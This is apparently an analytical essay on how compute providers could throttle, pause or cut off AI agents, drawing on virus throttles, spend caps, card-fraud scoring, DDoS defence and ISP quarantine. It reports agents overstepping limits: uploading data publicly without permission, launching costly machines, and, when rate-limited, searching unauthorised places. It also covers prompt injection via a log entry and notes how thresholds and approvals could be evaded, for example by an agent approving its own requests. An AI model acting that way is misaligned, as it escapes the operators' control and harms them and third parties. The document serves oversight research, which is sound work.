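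*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) turned this into a program that keeps a list of five recently contacted addresses, called the working set. A connection to an address in the set goes through immediately. If the set is full, a connection to a new address joins a queue. Once a second, the throttle releases the connection at the front of the queue, along with any others to the same address, and puts that address in the working set in place of the oldest one. If the queue reaches 100 connections, the throttle blocks all further connection attempts from the machine.

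The queue therefore both slows a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and helps detect it. A connection delayed by mistake still goes through, usually after a second or so, while a long queue is good evidence of a worm. A worm that tries 20 new addresses a second adds about 19 connections a second to the queue, so it should reach the limit in a little over five seconds. Twycross and Williamson measured 5.44 seconds, during which five connections got out. The throttle stopped Nimda, a real worm that tried more than 100 connections a second, in a quarter of a second, after one connection got out.

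The throttle is weaker against slow worms. At two new addresses a second, a worm would take about 100 seconds to fill the queue, and at one a second it would never fill it. But the throttle would still have removed the speed that made these worms so destructive. Twycross and Williamson mention another worm, SQLSlammer, that infected an estimated 75,000 machines in 30 minutes, the same amount of time that OpenAI's rule gives staff to show that an alert is false.

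A throttle on one computer protects the others from it, so the benefit depends on how many computers have one. Twycross and Williamson released the Nimda worm on a network of 16 machines. Without throttles, it infected all of them in just over 20 minutes. Installing throttles on a quarter or half of the machines didn't slow it down. With throttles on 75%, it reached only about half the machines in the same time and still hadn't infected all 16 after more than 70 minutes. With throttles on every machine, it couldn't spread. The traffic it caused fell more steadily as throttles were added, by about a quarter when 25% of machines had them and by about 90% when 75% did.

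In ordinary office computing in 2003, colleagues who tried the throttle reported no network problems, and in simulations on recorded office traffic it never misidentified legitimate use as a worm. An agent doing research might visit dozens of new sites in a few minutes, but a limit of one new address a second would probably delay it little, since it also has to stop and call its model. The DN42 agent's planned scan would have filled the queue almost immediately. But the throttle would not have reduced the bill, because a rented machine costs the same whether or not its connections go through.

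### Limits on an agent's tool calls

*AgentCgroup* applies throttling and freezing to agents, though its purpose is to let several agents share a machine fairly. Zheng and colleagues found that an agent's memory use stays steady at about 185 megabytes between commands and rises far higher during them. In the most extreme case, memory peaked at 4,060 megabytes, 15.4 times the average of 264, and fell back within seconds. A fixed memory limit for the whole agent would either be wastefully high or kill the agent during a normal burst.

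Their system instead places each command the agent runs in its own group of processes, with its own limit. When memory runs short, it first slows the less important agents and then, if necessary, freezes them. It makes these decisions inside the operating system within microseconds, because a separate monitoring program would often react after the burst had ended.

To test this, they replayed recordings of three agents at 50 times normal speed. When the agents together needed about 1,233 megabytes of memory but had only 1,100, an ordinary system killed one of them. With throttling, all three finished, and the most important one took 2.8% longer. In a second test with slightly more memory, 95% of the important agent's memory requests finished within 50 milliseconds with throttling, compared with 71 without it. These small tests used recordings, so they don't show how a live agent would respond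 to being slowed, or to the messages the design can send it suggesting a less demanding approach.

The recordings also suggest that heavy or repetitive use is a poor sign of danger. Between 85% and 97% of the tasks, depending on the model, included at least three consecutive attempts at the same test command, and one included 56. A rule that froze any agent that repeated itself would have stopped nearly all of these harmless runs. A provider could instead use the same per-command groups to freeze a single suspicious command and let the rest of the agent continue.

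RATION, a research system from the AI company Perplexity and two universities, looks for danger. It is designed mainly to counter prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. The paper, *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a log entry that gets an agent to restart a service again and again. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline.

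As a task proceeds, RATION counts tokens, all tool calls, and the tool calls that change data or contact someone outside. It sets a threshold for each count at the level that 95% of past harmless runs of similar tasks did not exceed. When a call would take the agent past a threshold, RATION holds the call and asks the agent to reconsider. It then raises that threshold by 50% so that it doesn't interrupt the agent at every step. RATION also has hard rules, such as blocking an email to anyone other than the one recipient the user named.

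About 5% of harmless runs will exceed any given one of these thresholds, and between 5% and 15% will exceed at least one, depending on how often the same runs exceed more than one. That rate is tolerable if crossing a threshold only triggers a question, but it would be alarming if crossing one shut the agent down.

Because the threshold rises, the counts alone never stop an agent permanently. If the threshold starts at 20 calls, it rises to 30, then 45, then 67.5. An agent that ignored every request to reconsider could reach 1,000 calls with only ten interruptions. Similarly, pH accepted new behaviour as normal once a program had accumulated enough anomalies.

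*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives each part of a task a single fixed budget of model tokens. All model calls pass through a gateway outside the agent's control, which works out the most tokens a call could use and sets aside that many before sending it. An agent that runs out can try to recover using a shared reserve, but the reserve doesn't refill. This caps total token use, which a token bucket can't do. However, an unexpectedly hard but legitimate task may use up both its budget and the reserve and then stop unfinished.

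### What cloud companies offer now

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends that customers who build agents set budgets for each cycle of the agent's work, each task and each day, and place the checks where nothing the agent says can override them. It recommends slowing the agent down as the daily budget runs low, and cutting off a single session if it gets stuck in a loop. This division is sensible because slowing a runaway loop only makes it waste money for longer.

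The thresholds in AWS's advice mostly trigger alerts. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* suggests starting with an alert when a session uses five times its average number of tokens, or when tool calls reach three times their normal rate. It advises customers to collect two to four weeks of data on normal use first. For services that many customers share, AWS's *AGENTPERF07-BP02 Implement tenant-aware performance isolation and throttling* recommends limits that tighten when the system is busy, regardless of whether a customer looks suspicious.

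AWS's containment advice comes closer to resource gating. AWS recommends choosing measurements that suit each agent, such as outgoing emails for a customer-support agent or commands run for a coding agent, and revoking the agent's credentials within minutes of a serious deviation. But the customer has to build all this, so it offers no protection when the customer is the attacker.

Google Cloud offers a ready-made control, a monthly spend cap that takes effect within minutes. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) announced it in July 2026, along with alerts for unusual AI spending, which only notify people. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, a cap blocks new use of one service in one project, lets requests already under way finish, and deletes nothing. The block lasts until the next month begins or someone lifts it,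 and services can then take up to an hour to recover fully.

The caps cover Google's Gemini models, its agent platform and two services for running code. They don't cover ordinary virtual machines, so they would not have limited the DN42 agent's main expense. Anyone with the right permission can lift an active cap, and Google Cloud notes that moving the project to another billing account also lifts it. The cap therefore has the same weakness as AWS's quarantine policy.

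A delay of a few minutes can still be expensive. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* reports that an earlier version of the caps had a delay of about ten minutes, and that users had to pay for anything they spent in the meantime. At the accounting agent's rate of about $14 a second, a $1,000 cap with that delay would have let the bill reach roughly $9,300, which is over $40,000 less than the company paid. Google gains some of this speed by using estimated costs, so a pricing error like the one at AWS in July could wrongly block a customer.

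Cloudflare (2026) sells a gateway that sits between a company's programs and the model providers. It tracks spending in dollars, and at the limit it either blocks further requests or sends them to a cheaper model. Switching models reduces what the agent can do but lets it keep working. A weaker model might also make more mistakes. In a version that Cloudflare was testing with selected customers in June, each agent can have its own identity and budget. That would solve the problem with shared keys that Kelly described, because a company could limit one agent without stopping the others.

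The table sorts these controls by what sets them off.

| Control | What it reacts to | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AWS launch limit | Rate of requests | Refuse further launches for a while |
| AWS cost advice | Spending, repeated cycles and tool calls | Slow the agent or cut off the session |
| AWS containment advice | Behaviour | Revoke the agent's credentials |
| Google Cloud spend caps | Spending | Block new use of one service |
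| Cloudflare limits | Spending | Block requests or use a cheaper model |
| AgentCgroup | Shortage of memory or processor time | Throttle, then freeze |
| RATION | Behaviour and token use | Ask the agent to reconsider, or block the action |

Only RATION and AWS's containment advice respond to behaviour in the way resource gating requires, and in both cases the party running the agent has to install the control. AWS's launch limit is the only control in the table that a provider imposes on customers who haven't asked for it, and it applies regardless of what the machines are for.

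Spending controls catch some dangerous agents, but spending is a poor measure of behaviour. An agent that steals a password or deletes a database may cost so little to run that no spending limit would stop it. These controls work best when they cover a narrow part of the account's spending. InfoQ reports that an alert for Bedrock alone reveals a stolen key sooner than one for the account's total spending.

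### When delay reduces harm

All throttling relies on a slower agent doing less harm. In the simplest case, each action does about the same amount of damage, *h*. If the agent takes *r* actions a second and people need *T* seconds to stop it, the total damage is about *h* × *r* × *T*. Slowing the agent to a tenth of its speed cuts the damage to a tenth, and freezing it cuts it to zero.

The accounting agent fits this description well. It made about 15,000 calls in an hour at roughly $3.33 each. A limit of one call every ten seconds would have allowed 360 calls in that hour, costing about $1,200, and would have worked without anyone understanding the fault. The agent that keeps restarting a service is similar, and so are worms, because each new connection is another chance to infect a machine.

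Slowing an agent does not stop it, so something else has to end the episode. At one call every ten seconds, the accounting agent would still have finished its 15,000 calls in about 42 hours and cost the same $50,000 if nobody had looked into it. A deadline can also end an episode. The DN42 agent said its credential would expire the following week, so a throttle would have prevented any launch it delayed past that date.

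Delay is much less useful when a single action does the damage. In one case OpenAI disclosed, an agent uploaded data to a public site without permission. A limit of one action every ten seconds would have delayed the upload by at most ten seconds. To prevent this kind of harm, the delay has to last longer than people take to notice and respond, which in effect makes it a pause. pH's two-hour delays were long enough, but its 0.64-second delays were too short to stop the intruder from getting a root shell.

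Du and colleagues tested RATION's controls by adding them one after another, which gives a rough idea of how much counting actions helps. The table shows how often attackers achieved their goal in two sets of test tasks, AgentDyn and the telecom part of the DTap benchmark.

| Controls in use | AgentDyn | DTap telecom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 42.3% |
| Limits on single actions, taken from the user's request | 22.4% | 17.2% |
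| Limits on totals, taken from the user's request | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| A list of permitted tools | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Thresholds based on past runs | 1.4% | 6.4% |

Cumulative limits across several actions account for about a third of the improvement on AgentDyn and only about 7% on DTap, and rules about single actions account for the rest. The shares might have been different if Du and colleagues had added the controls in another order, but the pattern makes sense because an attacker often wants only one unauthorised email or payment. The thresholds based on past runs, the closest thing here to a behavioural gate, made no difference to attacks on DTap. They helped on AgentDyn, but also reduced the share of users' tasks that agents completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%.

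Slowing an agent can also lead it to do something worse. In another test of RATION, a web service refused an agent's requests because the agent had sent too many, with no attacker involved. Without a defence, the agent behaved unsafely in 11.1% of runs, for example by searching in places the user had not authorised. RATION reduced this to zero. A provider that throttles by returning errors should therefore expect some agents to try to get around the limit. Holding the request and answering late, as the virus throttle does, gives the agent less reason to try something else, although a long enough wait will also end in an error.

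When a single action can do the damage, the provider or operator needs a check before the action happens. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes such checks for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. One rule refuses any request from an agent to delete a running service. The agent can instead submit the deletion as a proposed change, which a person reviews and can later reverse. This gives the reviewer time to stop the deletion, however fast the agent is working. The paper reports no measurements, and the rule protects only the services that someone thought to include.

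## What card-fraud scoring and DDoS defence teach

Checking each action beforehand is practical only if most actions can pass without human review. Banks have run such a check on card payments for decades. A computer assesses each payment almost instantly and can approve it, refuse it or require more proof of identity from the customer.

### How a bank scores a card payment

Suppose a customer buys headphones online for €180 at two in the morning, using a new phone. The customer's bank turns these details into features, the measurements that a model takes as input. Under the agreed text of a new payments regulation (Council of the EU, 2026), European payment firms may use data including the payment's amount, time and recipient, the account's past payments, the device and its internet address, and the customer's usual behaviour. They must also consider lists of stolen credentials, known fraud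 patterns and signs of malicious software.

Most of these features mean little until the bank compares them with other payments. A payment of €180 is ordinary for one customer and ten times the usual amount for another. Banks therefore also calculate features such as the number of payments in the past hour or the number of different cards used on the same phone.

A model combines the features into a score that estimates how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. The bank might approve payments that score below 1%, refuse those above 30% and ask for more proof in between. If the payment for the headphones scores 4% because the phone is new and the hour is unusual, the bank asks the customer to confirm the purchase in its app. This check stops a thief who has only the card number and takes the real customer a few seconds.

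This is a step-up check. European law calls it strong customer authentication and generally requires two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a fingerprint. For online payments, the check must also tie the customer's approval to one amount and one recipient, so a thief who intercepted the approval for the headphones couldn't use it to send €2,000 to someone else.

The bank finds out later whether it was right. If a thief did buy the headphones, the card's owner will probably notice the charge and dispute it, and the bank will take the money back from the shop. This reversal, called a chargeback, can come weeks or months after the payment. It gives the bank a label, which is a record of whether the payment was fraudulent that the model can learn from. Payments that nobody disputes are labelled honest. Some labels are wrong, because some customers never notice a fraudulent charge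 and others dispute things they did buy.

A refused payment never produces a chargeback, so the bank doesn't learn whether the refusal was right. This makes wrongly refused payments much harder to count than fraud. A bank can estimate their number by approving a small random sample of the payments it would normally refuse, and accepting the losses. A compute provider could hardly let a random sample of agents keep running when they appear to be stealing passwords.

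### The European fraud-rate rule

In Europe the step-up check is the default for online payments, but a firm with little fraud may skip it for smaller amounts. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No …/.. supplementing Directive 2015/2366* (2017) sets the limits.

| Payments up to | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
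| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of a firm's fraudulent online payments of one type, divided by the value of all its online payments of that type. A firm with 50 cents of card fraud in every €1,000 has a rate of 0.05% and can skip the check on payments of up to €250. To skip it on payments of up to €500, the firm would have to cut that fraud to 10 cents in every €1,000. The European Banking Authority (EBA) gives the same card rates for the €100 and €250 limits in its guidance on the rule.

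For cards, a firm can skip the check on a larger payment only if it has shown that a smaller share of its payments are fraudulent. The payment limits and fraud rates roughly balance. If payments at the limit are as likely to be fraudulent as any others, the average loss on one is 13 cents at €100, 15 cents at €250 and 5 cents at €500.

Besides a low fraud rate, *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, the British copy of the rule, requires a real-time analysis that finds no warning signs in the payment, such as abnormal spending. A firm that exceeds its permitted fraud rate for two quarters in a row loses the exemption. According to the EBA, each firm qualifies on its own fraud rate, whatever the rates of the other firms involved in the payment. A firm that reduces its fraud therefore benefits directly, because its customers can pay with less trouble.

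The new regulation had not changed these figures by early November 2026. Berryman (2026) reported in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council had adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, but Parliament still had to vote. The agreed text keeps the exemption and leaves the details to new standards, which the EBA must draft within a year of the regulation entering into force. Most of the regulation would apply only 21 months after entry into force, so the current amounts and rates could easily last until late 2028.

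The text also puts more pressure on firms to monitor payments. If the customer's bank can't show that the payment firms on both sides checked a payment, it must refund the customer, unless the customer acted fraudulently.

### A similar allowance for compute

A compute provider could let agents spend up to a certain amount before their operator has to confirm, and raise that amount for customers whose agents have rarely caused harm. The European rule measures payment firms, not their individual customers, so the closest match would be a sandbox platform that rents its machines from a cloud company. If few of the platform's agents caused harm, the cloud company could let all of them start larger jobs without confirmation. The platform would then have a good reason to screen its own customers.

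Showing that harmful runs are rare takes many runs, even if none of them causes an incident. After *n* runs without an incident, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful runs is below about 3/*n*. A platform would therefore need about 2,300 harmless runs to show a rate below 0.13%, and about 30,000 to show one below 0.01%. A busy platform might reach those numbers in days, but an operator with a single agent might never reach them. The calculation also assumes that harm is detected, and agents have no equivalent of the cardholder who checks a monthly statement and reports fraud.

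Someone would also have to decide whose record an incident belongs to. The EBA will have to settle a similar question for payments, because its new standards must cover how to allocate fraud rates between the customer's side and the shop's. If Modal had counted the Hugging Face incident against its customer, it would have punished the customer for a careless setting. To count it against OpenAI, Modal would have needed to know that the agents were OpenAI's.

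If the DN42 agent really ran six sets of machines, each set cost about $1,090 a day. With an allowance of $100 a day, the first set would have triggered a request for confirmation. AWS knows the price of a machine before starting it, so it could have asked without waiting for billing data. Such a request would inconvenience honest customers very little, unlike a refusal.

The request should include the number of machines and the daily cost, just as the payment check shows the amount and the recipient. The agent said the DN42 operator had already given permission for the project. The operator might well have answered differently if asked about spending $1,090 a day, and each further set of machines would have needed its own approval.

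This works only if the request reaches a person. An agent that can read its operator's email could approve its own launches, so the request has to go to a device or account the agent can't access. The European text also requires the extra check when a customer remotely raises a spending limit or changes a password. Anyone with the right permission can lift Google Cloud's spend caps and AWS's key quarantine, and requiring the same check there would fix that weakness.

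Many agents work overnight, when nobody is there to confirm their requests. Payment law deals with a similar problem in subscriptions. The customer passes the check once, when agreeing to the subscription online, and later charges go through without it. For recurring credit transfers, the agreement must state the frequency and amount of the payments, including when the amount can vary. An operator could likewise approve a job in advance, for example up to ten machines for one week at no more than $200 a day. The provider would then ask for confirmation only when a request falls outside those terms.

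The comparison with card fraud is much weaker for harm to other people. Capping a card payment at €100 also caps what a thief can take with that payment. A cap on compute spending likewise limits the loss from runaway loops and stolen cloud keys, but it does little against an agent that can harm others with little compute. Asking the operator to confirm requests doesn't help if the operator is the attacker, because they will confirm every one.

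### How DDoS defence recognises a flood

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or network with traffic from many machines until it can't serve its real users. The defender can't wait months for labels, so it compares the traffic with a baseline, a record of what is normal for that site.

A simple system measures how many requests arrive per second and updates the baseline every minute:

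new baseline = 0.9 × old baseline + 0.1 × latest measurement

The system also tracks how much the measurement usually varies, and may keep separate baselines for different hours and days. Suppose a shop normally gets 200 requests a second, give or take 40, and the system raises an alert when traffic exceeds the baseline by five times that variation. The threshold is then 400 requests a second, and an attack of 20,000 crosses it in the first second.

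A patient attacker could avoid the alert by raising traffic by 10 requests a second every minute. The baseline would rise too, so traffic would stay only about 100 requests a second above it, well within the margin of 200. The attack would reach 20,000 requests a second after 33 hours. Defenders therefore also set fixed ceilings, based on what the site's servers can handle. A provider that learns each agent's normal behaviour would need fixed ceilings for the same reason.

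Once traffic crosses the threshold, the system looks for a feature the unwanted traffic shares. This is sometimes easy. In DNS amplification, the attacker sends small queries to the servers that look up internet addresses and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send their much larger replies to the victim. Because the victim never asked for these replies, the defender can drop them all without losing real visitors.

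When traffic is more ambiguous, the defender may limit how many requests it accepts from each address. It can also send a challenge, which is either a test that an ordinary browser passes automatically or a puzzle for a person to solve. Like a bank's step-up check, the challenge lets an honest visitor through after a short delay.

A sudden crowd of real visitors is especially hard to tell from an attack. When tickets for a popular concert go on sale, thousands of people load the same page in the same second from addresses all over the country. Real visitors tend to load the pictures, pause to read and come from places where the site has customers, but attackers can imitate all of this with ordinary browsers on infected home computers. Blocking real visitors by mistake is also most expensive then, because many of them are there to buy. The site's owner can reduce the risk by telling the defender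 about the sale in advance, and an AI agent's operator could tell a compute provider about a planned burst of work.

Most attacks are so fast that the response almost has to be automated. In the third quarter of 2026, Cloudflare (2026) blocked 18.2 million attacks on networks, about one every 0.44 seconds and roughly three times as many as a year earlier. Of these, 96% ended within ten minutes. Under OpenAI's rule, staff have 30 minutes to show that an alert is false, so nearly all of these attacks would have ended before the deadline. Cloudflare benefits if the threat looks large because it sells DDoS protection, though it includes a basic version free. Its report gives the amount of traffic it blocked but not the number of real visitors it turned away by mistake.

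Attackers also change their methods quickly. One technique, which bounces traffic off a directory service called CLDAP, surged in the first half of the year and then fell by 99.5% in the third quarter, while DNS amplification rose by 215%. A defence trained to recognise only CLDAP attacks would have been almost useless within three months.

### Protecting the target or restraining the source

Unlike DDoS defence, which protects the receiver of the traffic, resource gating restrains the source. The receiver has asked for protection, knows roughly what traffic it wants, and suffers from any mistakes itself. A compute provider that gates an agent acts against its own paying customer, often to protect strangers. It also sees only the traffic leaving its own machines, which may look modest. If 10,000 machines each send two requests a second, the target gets 20,000 a second, but a provider hosting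 ten of them sees only 20.

Receivers can help by reporting what they see. Cloudflare gives hosting companies and internet providers a free list of addresses used in attacks, and more than 800 networks have signed up. A similar list for agents would have helped AWS in the DN42 case, because the volunteers understood within hours what the agent was planning.

It's harder to know how much action at the source reduces attacks overall. Early in 2026, law enforcement dismantled four of the largest botnets, which are networks of infected machines under an attacker's control. Cloudflare suggests this may be why attacks above one terabit per second fell from 805 in the second quarter to 251 in the third. But the timing doesn't fit very well, because the number rose about sixfold between the first and second quarters. Cloudflare (2026) counted 935 such attacks in the first half of the year, which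 leaves 130 for the first quarter.

### Quarantine by an internet provider

Internet providers' quarantine of infected customers is a closer precedent for resource gating. Like the virus throttle, it restrains the infected machine to protect everyone else. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied quarantine at a European provider with several million customers. The infections came from Mirai, malware that spreads among cameras, video recorders and other household devices and uses them for attacks.

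Shadowserver, a non-profit, sent the provider a daily list of infected addresses. The provider put each listed customer's connection into a "walled garden", where only 41 approved domains worked, including webmail, online banking and clean-up tools. Customers who tried to browse anywhere else saw a page explaining the infection and how to remove it.

Customers could release themselves from quarantine at once by filling in a form saying what they had done to fix the problem. After two quarantines within 30 days, they lost this option and had to ask the provider's staff to release them. If a customer did nothing, the provider released them after 30 days.

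From November 2017 to April 2018, Çetin and colleagues randomly assigned customers newly reported as infected to quarantine, to an email with the same advice, or to a control group that received no notice for 14 days. They watched for another 21 days and counted a customer as still infected if Mirai reappeared.

| Group | Customers | Clean within 14 days | Median length of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
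| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Most of the 92% of quarantined customers who got rid of Mirai would have done so anyway. Quarantine raised the share by about 18 percentage points, removing roughly two-thirds of the infections that would otherwise have remained. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were small, so the true effect could be quite a bit larger or smaller. Email had no measurable effect, which is a bad sign for cloud controls that only send an alert.

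Restarting a device removes Mirai from its memory, which probably explains part of the recovery in the control group. Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation for why reinfection was so rare. When they restarted infected devices in a laboratory, most caught Mirai again within an hour, but only five of the 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the experiment showed signs of infection during the following five months.

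A provider that tests resource gating would need a control group too. Many agents stop causing trouble without the provider intervening, because a credential expires, a loop finishes or the operator notices the bill. If a provider paused 100 suspicious agents and 92 caused no further trouble, it couldn't tell from that figure alone whether the pauses had helped.

Quarantine also caused problems for customers. Of the 137 the provider quarantined in the experiment and the earlier period, 22 said they couldn't work because of it and six threatened to cancel their contracts. Some were running small businesses on a household connection. Nearly half called the help desk, compared with three of the 40 who got only an email. The provider cut off each household's whole connection because of one device, much as a cloud company might suspend a whole account because of one agent.

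About a third of the quarantined customers said they had run a virus scanner on their computer, which can't remove malware from a camera. Their provider couldn't tell them which device was infected. A compute provider could do better by naming the credential and machines involved.

These costs help explain why only a fraction of internet providers had a walled garden when Çetin and colleagues wrote. The provider pays for the system and the staff and risks losing customers, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Çetin and colleagues suggest that governments may need to make providers liable. Compute providers have a somewhat stronger motive to intervene when an agent runs up a bill that the customer will dispute, but not when it quietly attacks someone else and the customer pays on time.

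The owner of an infected camera is also a victim and usually wants to fix it. The company whose accounting agent got stuck in a loop was in the same position and would surely have welcomed a pause. But an attacker would lie convincingly on the release form and carry on. The limit on self-release would catch them at the third quarantine, unless they had opened a new account by then.

### What carries over to agents

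The table compares the conditions under which these defences work with those a compute provider would face.

| | Card payments | DDoS traffic | Infected devices | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled cases | Very many | Millions of attacks a quarter | Hundreds at the provider studied | Few public ones |
| Feedback | Weeks or months | Seconds or minutes | Days | Hours, weeks or never |
| Undoing a mistake | Pay again | Reload the page | Fill in a form | Resume, if the pause was short |
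| Adversary | Tests the limits with small purchases | Changes methods within months | Usually not the device's owner | May change approach within one run |

The lack of labelled cases is probably the biggest obstacle to training a risk score for agents. The many agents in the Hugging Face incident came from one company's tests and worked together, so a model trained on them would learn mostly about that incident. Detecting Mirai took few labels because each of its probes carries a number that should be random but instead matches the address it is probing. An ordinary packet would match by chance only about once in 4.3 billion. Harmful agents have no known mark of this kind. For now, providers would do better to set fixed rules about specific acts and question the operator than to copy a bank's fraud model.

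Compute providers could collect labels faster by sharing cases. Under the agreed European text, payment firms must exchange data about customers whom they have objective reasons to suspect of fraud. A firm may not end a customer's contract solely because of another firm's report without first assessing that report. Compute providers would need a similar safeguard. Otherwise, one provider's false alarm could get a harmless operator banned by all of them.

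Feedback on agents is slow and incomplete. A DDoS defender can drop some traffic and see within seconds whether the site recovers. A provider that pauses an agent just before it does harm never sees the harm, so it can't confirm that the pause was needed. A bank that refuses a payment has the same problem. The operator's reply could provide some evidence. A prompt confirmation with a sensible explanation suggests a false alarm, and silence from an unpaid account suggests the danger was real, but neither is as reliable as a chargeback.

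A mistaken pause does little harm only if someone deals with it quickly. The European text gives payment firms 15 business days to answer a complaint. That might be tolerable for a customer who can pay with another card, but it is far too long to leave an agent frozen. The walled garden, which lets customers release themselves immediately by filling in a form, is a much better model for a first offence, as long as the agent can't fill in the form itself.

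Card thieves and DDoS attackers learn across many attempts, and a defender can often spot the early ones. An agent can adapt during a single run, because it can infer something about the rule from a refused request. Banks seldom explain a declined payment in full, which limits what a thief can learn. A compute provider faces a harder choice, because an honest operator needs to know exactly what went wrong. The provider could send the agent a plain refusal and give the operator the details through a separate channel, but an attacker who is the operator would still see them.

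## What false alarms cost

A provider that wrongly cuts off an agent may destroy hours of the agent's work, whereas when a bank wrongly refuses a card payment, the customer can usually pay with another card. The provider will probably also make this mistake more often than one would expect from the accuracy of its rule, because almost every agent it watches is harmless.

### The base-rate problem

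*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) uses a medical test to explain the base-rate fallacy. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive still has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many more healthy people that the test wrongly flags about 100 of them for every sick person it finds.

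Axelsson then applied this to software that looks for intruders on a computer network. A site with a couple of dozen users might log 100,000 events a day, two of which belong to real intrusions. If the software catches both and wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are real. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, it would have to flag no more than one harmless event in 100,000. The catch rate matters much less. At that false-alarm rate, if the software caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would still be real.

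The same calculation works for agents. The base rate *b* is the share of all sessions that are in fact harmful. If a rule catches a share *d* of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, then

share of alarms that are real = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose a provider hosts a million sessions a day, 100 of them are harmful, and its rule catches 95% of those. The table shows the result for two false-alarm rates.

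| | 1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 9,999 | 100 |
| All alarms | 10,094 | 195 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 49% |

A 1% false-alarm rate would be good by current standards. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work, which would mean over 30,000 false alarms a day at this scale.

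The false alarm rate also depends on whether the provider counts actions or sessions. If a rule misfires on one harmless action in 10,000, and the provider checks every action in a 100-action session, the rule will misfire in about 1% of sessions. It therefore belongs in the left-hand column, even though its per-action rate would put it in the right-hand one.

The people who answer the alarms might stop trusting even the better rule. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the journal version of the argument, cites studies of control rooms in power stations, paper mills and ships. These studies suggest that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

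Axelsson also compared the target of one in 100,000 with published tests of intrusion detectors. Several missed it by a factor of ten to a thousand, and a few came close. Detectors that looked for unusual behaviour did worst overall, which is another reason for compute providers to start with fixed rules about specific acts. Axelsson said that the assumed number of intrusions was a guess, and that proving detectors could never reach the target would take as much work as proving they could.

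### What a second signal adds

A provider could require two signals before it acts. Suppose the second signal also catches 95% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first signal's among both harmful and harmless sessions. Both signals would then flag about 90 of the 100 harmful sessions and 100 of the harmless ones, so 47% of alarms would be real. Requiring two mediocre signals would work nearly as well as using one excellent signal, but the provider would miss about ten harmful sessions a day instead of five.

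Signals from the same agent are rarely independent, because a large, legitimate project can set off several at once. If 30% of the harmless agents that set off the first signal also set off the second, about 3,000 harmless sessions would still raise an alarm, and only 2.9% of alarms would be real. Harmful agents can also make combining signals less effective, since an attacker who stays below one threshold will probably try to stay below the other.

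Evidence from outside the agent is more likely to be independent. Starting a big project does not by itself make it more likely that a website owner will complain of an attack on their site, or that the customer's agent's key will be found in public code.

### When to throttle and when to cut off

A provider can act without being sure that an agent is harmful. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive when few users are hackers, while ignoring every signal makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. Throttling is another, and a simple model shows when it is worth using.

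Suppose a harmful session does $100,000 of damage if nobody intervenes. Throttling averts $40,000 of this and costs an innocent customer $10. Cutting the agent off averts all of it and costs an innocent customer $5,000. If *p* is the probability that a flagged session is harmful, the expected cost of each response is

- do nothing: 100,000 × *p*
- throttle: 60,000 × *p* + 10 × (1 − *p*)
- cut off: 5,000 × (1 − *p*)

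Throttling is cheaper than doing nothing when 40,000 × *p* > 10 × (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 10/40,010 (0.025%). Cutting off is cheaper than throttling when 60,000 × *p* > 4,990 × (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 4,990/64,990 (7.7%).

If 1% of harmless sessions trigger a false alarm, a flagged session has a 0.9% chance of being harmful, so the provider should throttle it. If only 0.01% do, the chance is 49%, and the provider should cut the session off. The table shows each policy's total cost over a day.

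| Response to every alarm | 1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $9.5 million | $9.5 million |
| Throttle | $5.8 million | $5.7 million |
| Cut off | $50 million | $0.5 million |

The five harmful sessions that the rule misses add $0.5 million to every figure. Cutting off compute is the cheapest response when the false-alarm rate is below about 0.11%. Throttling every session without waiting for an alarm would cost innocent customers about $10 million a day and prevent only $4 million of harm.

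### If the figures are wrong

Throttling under the 1% rule would still be worthwhile if only ten sessions a day were harmful instead of 100, even though a flagged session would then have just a 0.095% chance of being harmful. Under the 0.01% rule, that chance would fall to 8.7%, which is only just enough to justify cutting a session off.

The provider's best response changes more if the harm is less serious. If a harmful session did $1,000 of damage and throttling prevented $400 of it, the two thresholds would rise to 2.4% and 89%. The provider should then ignore alarms from the 1% rule and throttle, but not cut off, sessions flagged by the 0.01% rule.

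Throttling may also fail to prevent any harm, as when an agent needs only one upload to leak a file. The provider must then either do nothing or cut the agent off, and cutting it off is cheaper above 4.8%. Under the 1% rule, the provider would have to let the agent continue.

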